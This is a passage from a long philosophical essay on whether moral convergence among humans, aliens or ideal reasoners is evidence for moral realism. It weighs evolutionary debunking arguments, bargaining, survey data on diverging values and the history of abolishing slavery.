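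Rival explanations of convergence make it weaker evidence for realism. If they raise the probability of convergence without realism from 0.1 to 0.4, then 40 of the 100 worlds without moral facts also have convergence, and your belief in realism rises only from 0.5 to 0.60. If the probability of convergence is also 0.4 when realism is true, your belief stays at 0.5, and convergence is no evidence either way.

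The figure of 0.60 is slightly too low. If shared ancestry can make people agree in a world without moral facts, it can presumably do so in a world with them. Suppose it has a one in three chance of producing convergence wherever nothing else would. The probability of convergence then rises from 0.1 to 0.4 without moral facts and from 0.6 to about 0.73 with them, so your belief in realism after convergence would be 0.65.

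The conclusion also depends on how likely someone thought realism was beforehand. On the original figures, someone who gave it a 10% chance would raise that to 40%, but would still think realism was probably false.

The 0.6 also depends on the assumption, brought out by McGrath's argument, that people can discover moral facts if there are any. Suppose that, if realism is true, there is a two in three chance that they can. Convergence might then have a probability of 0.85 if the facts are discoverable and 0.1 if they aren't, which gives a weighted average of 0.6. Convergence would then be evidence for discoverable moral facts, raising your belief in them from 33% to 81%, but evidence against undiscoverable ones, lowering your belief in them from 17% to 5%.

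It's hard to say what the real numbers should be. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned working draft, gives a reason for a low figure even if realism is true. What humans end up wanting will depend heavily on intelligence having developed in primates rather than in bees, lobsters or tigers. Primates would have to be very lucky to start close enough to the correct values to reach them when other animals wouldn't. But the draft also notes that rational agents might feel as strong a pull towards moral truth as towards mathematical truth, in which case their starting point wouldn't matter much.

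### Agreement among relatives

Shared ancestry is a natural explanation for agreement among human beings. A forum user commenting on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* cites the similarity of human brains as a reason to expect a lot of agreement on questions such as whether it's bad to enslave people. That is a sensible reason to predict agreement, but the more confidently we can predict it this way, the weaker that agreement is as evidence for independent moral facts.

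In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) raises a more general evolutionary problem for realists. She argues that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value, and that realists have to explain how this influence relates to independent moral truths.

Moral realists could say that evolution's influence on our values isn't related to moral truths at all. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your course, so that you would arrive only by luck. Or realists could say that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving descendants whether or not caring for children is good, so adding a moral truth doesn't help to explain why people value caring for them.

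Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this kind of argument with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true (one species does grow there), but you no longer have any reason to hold it. If everyone in your town had taken the same pill, you would all agree about baobabs, but your neighbours' agreement wouldn't be evidence that the belief is true.

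A realist can answer that people aren't stuck with the opinions evolution gave them. *Morality Isn’t Objective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a realist who thinks that evolution made people very clever, and that they then worked out the moral truths. We seem to have learned mathematics this way. The intelligence that helped our ancestors survive also allowed their descendants to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. So people can discover truths that played no part in the evolution of their abilities.

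The comparison is weaker for the premises of moral arguments. Singer and Scanlon are excellent at reasoning, but they disagree because they accept different premises. If evolution supplied the premises, cleverness might only help people apply them more consistently. A realist would also have to claim that clever people can recognise and correct a suspect premise, as a parent might by asking whether they value their own children above other people's only because of shared genes.

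Skarsaune (2011) argues in *Darwin and moral realism* that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had. He considers the claim that pain is bad. If it's true, evolution has given us at least one true belief about value, by producing animals that hate pain and think it bad. If it's false, we are hopelessly wrong about value, but that follows without any appeal to evolution.

But someone who had taken the baobab pill could argue the same way. If baobabs are native to Australia, he could say, the pill gave him a true belief. That is correct, but it gives him no reason to trust the pill. A realist might reply that we can't avoid relying to some extent on the faculty we are testing, since we also have to use our eyes to check that our eyes work. This is a fair point about very basic beliefs, such as that pain is bad. It's less reassuring about punishment, where people feel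 equally sure of opposite views.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the connection that Street finds unscientific, arguing that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. A course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), describes the common reply that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Most people find it much harder to accept that our reasons for belief depend on our attitudes than that our reasons for action do. This suggests that Street's argument proves too much, though the reply doesn't identify which step is wrong.

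Even if one of these replies succeeds, human agreement is still weak evidence of moral facts. The replies are meant to show that evolution doesn't prevent us from knowing moral truths. They don't make it any less likely that a species whose members inherit the same emotions would reach agreement even if there were no moral facts.

### Rules that any society needs

Intelligent aliens might face some of the same problems we do, even without sharing our ancestry. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt imagines one society whose members value paperclips "deep in their bones" and another whose members feel the same way about staples. Both would probably develop rules against stealing, because a society in which property is safe can make more of whatever it wants. They might even come to distribute resources in a roughly utilitarian way, but they would still disagree completely about what the resources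 were for.

Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately, and the behaviour of air helps explain this convergence. Likewise, the paperclip and staple societies could have similar laws because such laws help keep a society together. That explanation doesn't require independent moral facts.

Some naturalist realists would not regard this as a rival explanation. If moral facts are facts about which rules allow societies to flourish, then moral facts explain the agreement. But the agreement may cover less than most people want from morality. Rules against stealing are most useful among beings who could rob one another, so a much more powerful society might keep all its promises to its equals and see no reason to respect anyone else.

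A theory such as Thomas Hobbes's, which bases morality on what self-interested people would agree to, also predicts a good deal of convergence, but doesn't require any moral facts that exist before the agreement. To tell it apart from realism, we would have to look at questions on which the needs of social life and the supposed moral facts support different answers, such as how the powerful should treat beings that can neither help nor harm them.

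### Convergence without realism

Cotton-Barratt's two societies come from "Moral ~realism" (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) recommends it to people who want to think about whether there is moral truth. The post defends what Cotton-Barratt calls the convergent morality thesis, which is that the extrapolated wishes of a non-tiny fraction of possible minds would roughly coincide, both with one another and with what we would end up thinking was good.

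Cotton-Barratt gave the thesis a probability of about 75%, up from 60% in a draft two years earlier, though he said the figure wasn't robust and avoided committing himself to realism. His main reason for the estimate was that reflection already seems to bring people's views closer together. When people change their minds after moral reflection, they can often give arguments that would have persuaded their former selves. He also expected to move towards the views of intelligent people who had thought about a subject for a long time, more than they would move towards his. These impressions were weaker for people from very different cultures. They came mostly from contact with other people, so they are weak evidence about bees or lobsters, as he partly acknowledged.

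Cotton-Barratt thinks many of our moral intuitions developed because they helped people have more children and their societies prosper, but that we will eventually stop treating these benefits as their purpose. If so, he gives a 40% chance in the post that extrapolated values would differ significantly from person to person, a 15% chance that many humans would converge on values peculiar to our species, and a 45% chance that they would converge on something more universal, which some aliens would reach too. He considers the species-specific outcome least likely because it requires human minds to be unusually similar to one another in a way that matters for reflection.

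That last judgement seems doubtful. Human beings are much closer to one another than to any alien, because they share nearly all their genes and a long social history. It would therefore be no strange coincidence if the outcome treated them as a special group, and Street's account of evolution would lead us to expect this.

The 45% is also well below 75%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of Cotton-Barratt's confidence comes from something other than ordinary reflection, presumably the bargaining between distant minds that he discusses next.

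Someone can strongly expect convergence without believing in independent moral facts, which makes convergence weaker evidence for them. If convergence had a probability of 0.75 without realism, then even if realism guaranteed convergence, observing it would raise belief in realism only from 0.5 to 0.57. Cotton-Barratt reports that many of the intuitions that once made him sympathetic to realism now make him sympathetic to the convergent morality thesis.

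In a later exchange collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that convergence wouldn't prove moral realism but would point to something deeper than people happening to share opinions. When an argument changes his moral views, it feels to him like finding a mistake in a calculation rather than learning to enjoy avocado. Another participant, Manuel Del Río Rodríguez, replied that this was still anti-realism, since an electron's charge doesn't depend on what any group of experts or aliens would agree on. Del Río Rodríguez is right by the definition of realism used here, but a standard that many kinds of minds would reach through argument would still be very different from a personal taste.

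### Copying and bargaining

Agreement is weak evidence that a view is right if people got it from one another. Suppose a moral question has a right answer, and each of eleven people who think about it separately has a 60% chance of finding it and a 40% chance of settling on the opposite. They will all agree less than 0.4% of the time, but when they do, they will be right 99% of the time. If ten of them instead copy the first, they will always agree, but they will be right only 60% of the time. Someone who hears eleven identical answers therefore needs to know whether people reached them separately.

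Agreement can still be evidence when one person has influenced another, if the person influenced could have noticed a mistake. When a mathematician shows ten colleagues a proof, their agreement is better evidence than hers alone because each could have found an error. Similarly, if Tom persuades Vera with an argument she would have rejected had it been bad, her agreement adds some evidence. It adds very little if she agrees because she is tired of arguing or admires his confidence. Agreement between civilisations may also add little, because one may have adopted the morality of a richer neighbour along with its technology.

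Minds that never change their values could also appear to converge by making a deal. If the paperclip and staple societies met, they might agree to make equal numbers of each. Some philosophers think agents could do something similar without meeting, through "acausal trade", if each could predict what the other would do and acted accordingly. Cotton-Barratt thinks many minds might reach a shared idea of what to aim for in this way, although he isn't confident about how it would work.

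A commenter on his post objected that this would be compromise between minds that had failed to converge. Cotton-Barratt replied that he wasn't sure there was a clear line between convergence and trade, since learning what others want might affect someone's own reflection. Still, one rough test is whether the paperclip society would keep making staples if all the staple-lovers died. Its members would continue if they had come to care about staples, but would immediately go back to making only paperclips if they had just been keeping a bargain.

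Bargains also depend on what each party has to offer. Two equally powerful societies might split their resources in half, while a society with a hundred times the power of its neighbour could demand almost everything. Cotton-Barratt points out that an agent who takes part in such a deal may even be able to shift its terms a little. Independent moral facts wouldn't change because somebody gained bargaining power, so agreement that depended on the balance of power would be poor evidence of them.

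### Survivors and shared methods

A process can also impose a result on people without anyone agreeing to it. Reflection might do this, as when Armstrong's later selves kept removing every unclear boundary. Competition could too. *Should we expect moral convergence?* describes a power convergence hypothesis, in which many civilisations end up pursuing something like economic power, technology or a large population, which has little to do with what they ought to pursue.

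Among a hundred civilisations with different values, only one might care about expansion above all else. If that one keeps growing and absorbs the others, a later observer will find the same values everywhere, even if nobody changed their mind. To use this uniformity as evidence of moral truth, the observer would have to show that true values help civilisations expand, and there is little reason to assume they do.

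As with reflection, we can test this explanation by varying the supposed cause. If civilisations that were safe from competition ended up with different values from those that had to fight for resources, we should attribute the difference to competition.

### The most telling agreement

The best evidence would come from minds with independent origins. Suppose human convergence has raised your credence in realism to 0.60. You then learn that an alien species, which has had no contact with us, has reached the same detailed view of punishment. If this agreement had a probability of 0.3 given realism and 0.02 without it, your credence should rise to about 0.96. If the aliens had instead copied their views from our broadcasts, agreement might have a probability of 0.9 whether or not realism is true, and your credence would stay at 0.60.

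Agreement with aliens only about theft would be weaker evidence. The needs of social life might make such agreement 0.7 probable even without moral facts, compared with 0.8 if realism is true. Your credence in realism would then rise only from 0.60 to 0.63. Agreement on a detailed view that neither species needed for survival would be much stronger evidence. For example, there are many possible views about how to weigh a minute of agony against a year of mild discomfort. If two species with very different nervous systems arrived at the same ratio, it would be hard to explain this by luck or by the requirements of running a society.

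Convergence would be stronger evidence if it held across different methods as well as different minds. In the early 20th century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a given amount of gas. Some came from the jittering of tiny particles in water, others from radioactivity or the blue of the sky. They roughly agreed, which helped persuade many scientists that molecules were real, because there was no reason to expect an error in one method to recur in the others. Moral philosophy has no comparable result. Agreement among people who reflected by testing principles, by imagining other lives in detail and by living under different rules would be a start. The methods would also need to have different weaknesses, since two methods that both favor simplicity could agree on a principle that is simple but false.

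Convergence would also be stronger evidence if we understood why people's values had converged. Richard Ngo suggests in *Science-informed normativity* (2022) that very different values might refer to different aspects of the same phenomenon. Someone devoted to fairness and someone devoted to kindness might discover that they had been responding to the same thing. If this discovery also explained their earlier mistakes, it would be closer to what Williams asked for than agreement alone. The phenomenon might still be a feature of human psychology, so the realist would want non-human minds to find it too.

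Forethought uses the example of aeroplanes to show that people can hit a small target. Very few ways of arranging metal produce a machine that flies, but such machines are common because engineers were trying to build them. People could likewise find the best way to arrange the future by aiming for it. But engineers can watch an aeroplane take off, whereas nobody has a similar way to see whether a moral theory works. People therefore have to rely largely on agreement to test moral theories, and agreement is weak evidence for a theory if they would have agreed on it whether or not it was true.

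This problem is smaller when values converge on something unexpected, because evolution explains some moral conclusions much more easily than others. Dale and Saad report that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think evolution undercuts egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. Natural selection explains why animals care about themselves much more easily than why they would care equally about strangers on another continent. Dale and Saad also mention Wiegman's attempt to debunk retributive values on evolutionary grounds. If both arguments are sound, Rosa's view of punishment is more suspect than Tom's, and convergence on Tom's would be harder to explain away.

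But independent species could also reach Tom's view just because they all dislike arbitrary distinctions, as Armstrong's later selves did. To rule that out, we would need minds that were happy to treat similar cases differently and still ended up caring about everyone. Many philosophers would say that such minds weren't reasoning properly. If those philosophers are right, the test can't include such minds, and convergence among ideal reasoners could come from the requirements of reason, as Smith hoped, even if there are no independent moral facts.

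## Does the history of moral agreement favour realism?

We can't observe what ideal reasoners would conclude, but people have argued about morality for thousands of years and seem to have settled some of the arguments. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, and hardly anyone would defend that today. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith treated this kind of history as evidence of "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths", which people can discover by thought alone. He thought moral argument tends to bring people into agreement, and that the best explanation is that they are converging on these truths. His 1994 theory made moral truth depend on what ideal reasoners would want, so evidence of such truths would also be evidence that ideal reasoners would agree.

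Smith gave further reasons for optimism. People notice moral disputes more than the many opinions they share. Disputes about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights once looked as hopeless as today's, and argument helped end them. When a present dispute looks hopeless, we can often see that someone is reasoning badly.

But this induction works only if good arguments are what made people agree.

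### What else makes people agree

Sobel names four causes of past moral consensus that have nothing to do with ideal reasoning. The arguments behind it often contained factual or logical mistakes. Speakers often addressed people who were in no position to object. Speaker and audience usually shared a moral vocabulary, an upbringing and a culture. Some speakers were also persuasive for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments.

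Sobel says that history would support Smith only if it supplied a string of cases in which people from radically different cultures converged for the right reasons. Smith relied instead on communities whose members already shared words such as "brutal". People who share such words already agree about a good deal, so argument between them may only reveal agreement that was there from the start.

Smith also largely accepted Parfit's 1984 remark that secular ethics is still young because belief in God had held moral reasoning back. But Sobel points out that an overwhelming amount of the argument that produced past moral agreement relied on religious authority. If well-informed reasoners wouldn't rely on that authority, those cases can't show what such reasoners would conclude, which leaves Smith with very little history to generalise from.

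In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan adds more causes of agreement that he calls arational because they don't involve recognising good reasons. One is the fear of standing out. In a 1936 experiment, people in a dark room watched a stationary spot of light that seemed to move. They saw very different movements at first, but their judgements converged when they had to describe what they saw to a group.

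People can also want agreement for its own sake, as football teammates need shirts of the same colour but may not care which colour. Or they may gain something by adopting a particular view. Non-Muslims under Islamic rule could escape a special tax by converting, and Scandinavian nobles between the 8th and 12th centuries had political and economic reasons to become Christians. Later generations could then grow up sincerely believing what their ancestors had professed because it was useful.

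A realist might object that scientists also fear ridicule and want promotion, yet we take their agreement as evidence. Hassan answers that scientists usually agree about which experiment would settle a dispute, whereas people who disagree about morality share no comparable method. He also thinks scientists have less reason to fear dissenting, because they are rewarded for new discoveries.

A rival explanation weakens the evidence only to the extent that it is likely to be correct, so Hassan goes too far in concluding that the mere possibility of such explanations undermines the argument from history. But Hassan is right that we would need a real history of morality to know how much they contributed.

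### One direction on many issues

Explaining one moral change by fear and another by taxation seems less plausible if all the changes go in the same direction. Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that they do. Over the centuries, attitudes to war, murder, slavery, torture, execution, racial segregation, women's suffrage, democracy and colonies have become more liberal across most of the world. By "liberal" he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion.

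Huemer thinks it would be a huge coincidence if these changes had separate causes. If each of the nine attitudes were equally likely to move in either direction, independently of the others, the chance of all nine becoming more liberal would be 1 in 512. But if they had a common cause, nine changes in the same direction would be no more surprising than one. The argument works well against theories that explain each change separately, but it doesn't show that the common cause is moral truth.

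Huemer doubts that biology could be the cause, because attitudes have changed too quickly. Segregation laws ended in the United States in the 1960s, but not because racists had begun to have fewer children. Culture can change faster, but he thinks a cultural explanation still has to explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction.

His own explanation relies on reformers. Most people absorb the errors of their society, but a few are slightly less biased. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, because tolerating atheists would have been too great a break with his culture. Reformers tend to argue better than their opponents, and they are more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders. They therefore shift opinion a little, and the next generation of reformers can start from there.

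Huemer argues that the abolition of slavery could be predicted from its injustice, though he doesn't think the injustice literally caused anything. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, he says, so people would probably come to see in time that slavery is unjust. Since people tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust, they would probably abolish slavery. He adds that mathematical facts don't cause anything either, and we still know some of them.

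The claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate is the weak point, because this is what a sceptic doubts. The story about reformers would work just as well if articulate, influential people gradually spread whatever values they happened to prefer. Intellectuals also don't always lead in the liberal direction. Huemer himself quotes Friedrich Nietzsche, Henry Adams and Émile Zola to illustrate how people used to admire war.

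### Self-interest and sympathy

In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) argues that self-interest and empathy could have produced the liberal trend without moral facts playing any part. On his account, early human groups had tyrannical alpha males, as chimpanzees do. Hunter-gatherers eventually banded together against these males and enforced a rough equality, at least among men. Farming later allowed much larger populations, which needed rulers. Hierarchical societies with armies then wiped out or absorbed the more equal ones.

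Most people in a hierarchy dislike being pushed around, so they demand better treatment when they can. A king with an army is much harder to overthrow than a bully in a small band, which would explain why progress has been slow. One group's success also encourages others. The French revolutionaries proclaimed the rights of man in 1789, and in 1791 Olympe de Gouges published a declaration of the rights of woman, though it did not persuade the revolutionaries, who later executed her.

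Cofnas thinks that safety then makes people gentler, because people who rarely see violence become more sensitive to it, and they sympathise more easily with strangers they don't fear. Huemer had cited the fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 today, while granting that changing values were only part of the cause. Cofnas replies that the American murder rate has roughly halved since the 1990s, and nobody supposes that Americans disapproved of murder much less before then. Even very warlike people may hate war. A Yanomamö warrior in South America told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but couldn't trust their enemies to stop.

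A realist could say that empathy is how people detect moral truth. Cofnas replies, much as Street would, that natural selection favoured empathy because it led animals to help relatives and partners who returned favours. He argues that if his account and realism both predict the liberal trend, the trend supports neither over the other, but he doesn't claim to refute realism. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, goes further and argues that cultural evolution can explain modern moral progress while realism can't.

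Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts this criticism of robust realism but thinks that Cofnas has accidentally supported another view, that moral facts are facts about what would best serve people's own aims in the long run. On this view, someone who resists oppression out of self-interest is responding to the moral facts. Oppressors often have long-term reasons to give way too, because oppressed people tend to revolt.

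Arvan adds that historians could check the predictions of theories of this kind. David Gauthier argues that self-interested people accept fair rules because unrestrained competition harms everyone, for example through pollution. Arvan's own theory instead emphasises how little people know about their futures, which makes breaking moral rules risky. If societies became liberal mainly through one of these processes, that would favour the corresponding theory.

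Arvan calls his view a form of moral realism, but it doesn't meet the definition used here because it makes moral truth depend on people's aims. His view also makes it hard to condemn people who benefited from doing wrong. Arvan admits that some kings and slaveholders may have benefited from oppression all their lives. If a slaveholder died rich and contented, it's hard to see which of his aims he failed to serve. Yet most people are more certain that he did wrong than they are of any theory about self-interest.

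Cofnas notes that people throughout the world have become more concerned about animal welfare. Animals can't revolt or bargain, so fear of rebellion can't explain this change. Empathy can explain it, and so can Huemer's reformers. The evidence therefore counts against explanations based purely on self-interest, but it doesn't decide between Cofnas and Huemer.

### Are values really converging?

Huemer, Cofnas and Arvan all start from the premise that societies are converging, but recent survey evidence is mixed. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put answers to 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average for each question, and measured how widely the averages were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. The overall trend was modest (a standardised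 effect of 0.17, where 1 would be very large), but it was much stronger for some questions. The spread increased by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on the importance of obedience in children.

In 33 countries with data from each of three decades, values were further from the global middle in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but that distance did not change significantly afterwards. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries have become more alike. The effect of geographical closeness on similarity in values rose from 0.16 in the first round of surveys to 0.35 in the latest. People in neighbouring countries may be learning from each other or living under increasingly similar conditions, and neither explanation would require moral facts.

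Countries' moral views can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. Around 2000, the average acceptance of homosexuality was 0.49 in Canada and 0.29 in Hong Kong. Twenty years later it was 0.74 and 0.44, so the gap had grown by half. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, similarly reports that values emphasising individual freedom rose in almost every nation sampled, but fastest in knowledge-based economies and slowest in traditional ones.

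Such a gap might eventually close. Suppose 10% of people in each of two countries accept divorce. In one country the odds of acceptance (the number who accept it divided by the number who don't) grow by about 82% every decade, and in the other by about 35%. After 40 years, acceptance is 55% in the first country and 27% in the second. After 80 years the gap is even bigger, at 93% and 55%, but after 160 years acceptance is nearly 100% and 93%. Someone who stopped measuring after 80 years would have seen only divergence. Four decades of surveys therefore can't refute Huemer, who expects convergence to take centuries, but they also don't show the convergence he wants to explain.

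Some moral attitudes have become less liberal, although Huemer had written that it was hard to think of any that had. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) estimated how opinion on 33 moral issues had changed across 94 societies, though not every society had data on every issue. Acceptance of homosexuality rose fastest, at a rate that would take an evenly divided society to about 65% acceptance in ten years. But support for giving immigrants equal rights fell in the 25 countries with data, fast enough to go from 50% to 44% in that time, although a narrower analysis left the direction uncertain. In 35 countries, slightly more people came to think that parents can be justified in beating their children.

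Strimling and colleagues tested a theory of moral argument that seems similar to Smith's. They assume that nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, but that only some people, whom they call conservatives, also respond to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. Opinions that are easier to defend with the first kind of argument should therefore become more popular. The researchers asked 965 people in Greece and the United States which arguments suited which opinions, and found that the answers predicted how opinions had changed around the world. The effect was stronger in societies that relied more on arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. This could explain why countries have been moving apart even where they are moving in the same direction.

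Their mathematical model also shows how the opinion with the better arguments can spread among people who don't find those arguments especially persuasive. Let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold this opinion, and q the share of liberals in the population. In each round, the share of conservatives who hold it changes by d × s × q × (l − c), where d is the chance of hearing someone else's argument and s is the chance that an opposing argument persuades. If half the population is liberal, 60% of liberals and 50% of conservatives hold the opinion, and d × s is 0.1, the conservative share rises by half a percentage point. Conservatives change their minds because they hear arguments for the opinion more often as more liberals adopt it.

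If the theory is correct, Smith was right that argument can produce agreement. But the theory doesn't imply that the winning opinions are true. People might respond to arguments about harm because harm really matters morally, or because humans evolved to care about it, and the model would give the same results in both cases.

Even a worldwide trend needn't be evidence of independent facts. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about behaviour such as flirting at a funeral and singing on a bus. In the 26 societies with comparable answers from 20 years earlier, people had generally become more permissive, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Few people would conclude that humanity is discovering independent truths about singing on buses, so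 a realist needs a reason to interpret the trend in attitudes to divorce differently.

### How slavery ended

The abolition of slavery is probably the best case for Huemer, so it's worth checking against Sobel's conditions. Laws have clearly converged, since slavery is now illegal in every country, although most abolitions took place only in the last two hundred years. Laws can change without people changing their minds, but few people now defend slavery in public, so beliefs have almost certainly converged too.

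It's much less clear that people converged for the right reasons. Sometimes argument clearly mattered. In 1780, an enslaved woman known as Bett, later Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom, arguing that slavery violated the constitution, and won. Her argument was excellent, though Cofnas suspects that the court was receptive because Massachusetts already had a strong abolitionist movement.

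Force mattered more in the American South. Abraham Lincoln issued the Emancipation Proclamation partly to help win a war, and it freed most slaves only as his armies advanced. The slaveholders' defeat didn't mean they had been persuaded that slavery was wrong. Places also often didn't abolish slavery independently of one another. In 1833 the British Parliament abolished it in most of the empire, including colonies whose inhabitants had no vote on the decision. Abolition in each of those colonies can't count as a separate discovery that slavery is wrong.

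Appeals to people's feelings are harder to classify. Abolitionists distributed drawings of the conditions on slave ships. Cofnas treats the drawings' success as evidence that empathy drove the change, which on his view makes the change a poor guide to moral truth. But the drawings also gave people relevant information and helped them imagine it vividly, which Smith counts as part of good deliberation. Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* also showed readers how slaveholders abused people, but it portrayed the slaves as childishly helpless, and readers' sympathy may have depended partly on that false picture.

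Self-interest doesn't explain everything either. George Washington owned slaves but came to support abolition in principle. Huemer needs examples like this, because Washington changed his mind against his financial interests. However, Washington's will freed his slaves only after his wife's death, so he kept the benefits of slavery while he was alive even though he agreed that it should end.

American abolition largely fails to meet the condition that people come from radically different cultures. Abolitionists and slaveholders mostly spoke the same language, read the same Bible and praised the same revolution. Freeman could appeal to a principle that her opponents had already written into law. Her victory shows how argument can get people to apply a principle consistently, but not that argument could have persuaded them to adopt it.

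According to Cofnas, every observed nomadic foraging society, from the Amazon to the Australian outback, forbids political hierarchy, at least among men. These societies have very different cultures and could hardly have copied one another. But if Cofnas is right about the cause, they converged because nobody likes a bully, which would not meet Sobel's requirement that people converge for the right reasons. Smith needed many cases that combine good arguments with agreement across cultures. The slavery case has some good arguments, but among people who shared a culture, while foragers agree across cultures without much sign of argument.

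### From actual societies to ideal reasoners

Even if historians did find such cases, they would still have to show that people agreed because of better information and reasoning, which extrapolation is supposed to add. The realist David Brink made a promising start by considering only people whose attitudes had undergone "informed and reflective change". He thought that almost all of them had turned against practices like slavery.

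This is more relevant to ideal reflection than national averages are, but it requires a fair way to decide who counts as reflective. If we call planters who freed their slaves thoughtful and planters who became firmer defenders of slavery prejudiced, we will find the pattern whatever happened. Historians would need to identify the people who had read widely, heard the best opposing arguments and risked nothing by changing their minds before looking at what they concluded. Smith faced the same difficulty when he tried to say what was wrong with Shinger or Shcanlon without first deciding which of them was right.

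The surveys can't settle the question against realism either. Canadians and people in Hong Kong disagree about homosexuality, but neither group has heard every argument or learned every relevant fact. Their disagreement might disappear or grow after another thousand years of reflection. The surveys do count against the more modest hope that wealth and global communication would be enough to make people's values converge.

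Even a perfect record of human history would be weak evidence about the other possible reasoners in Smith's 1994 theory, some of whom would have no inherited sympathy and no human upbringing. History could better support a prediction about human beings. The most useful evidence would come from following the same people for years as they learned new facts and heard opposing arguments. Researchers could then see whether people who strongly disagreed at first came closer to agreeing, and whether they did so even when agreeing required some sacrifice.
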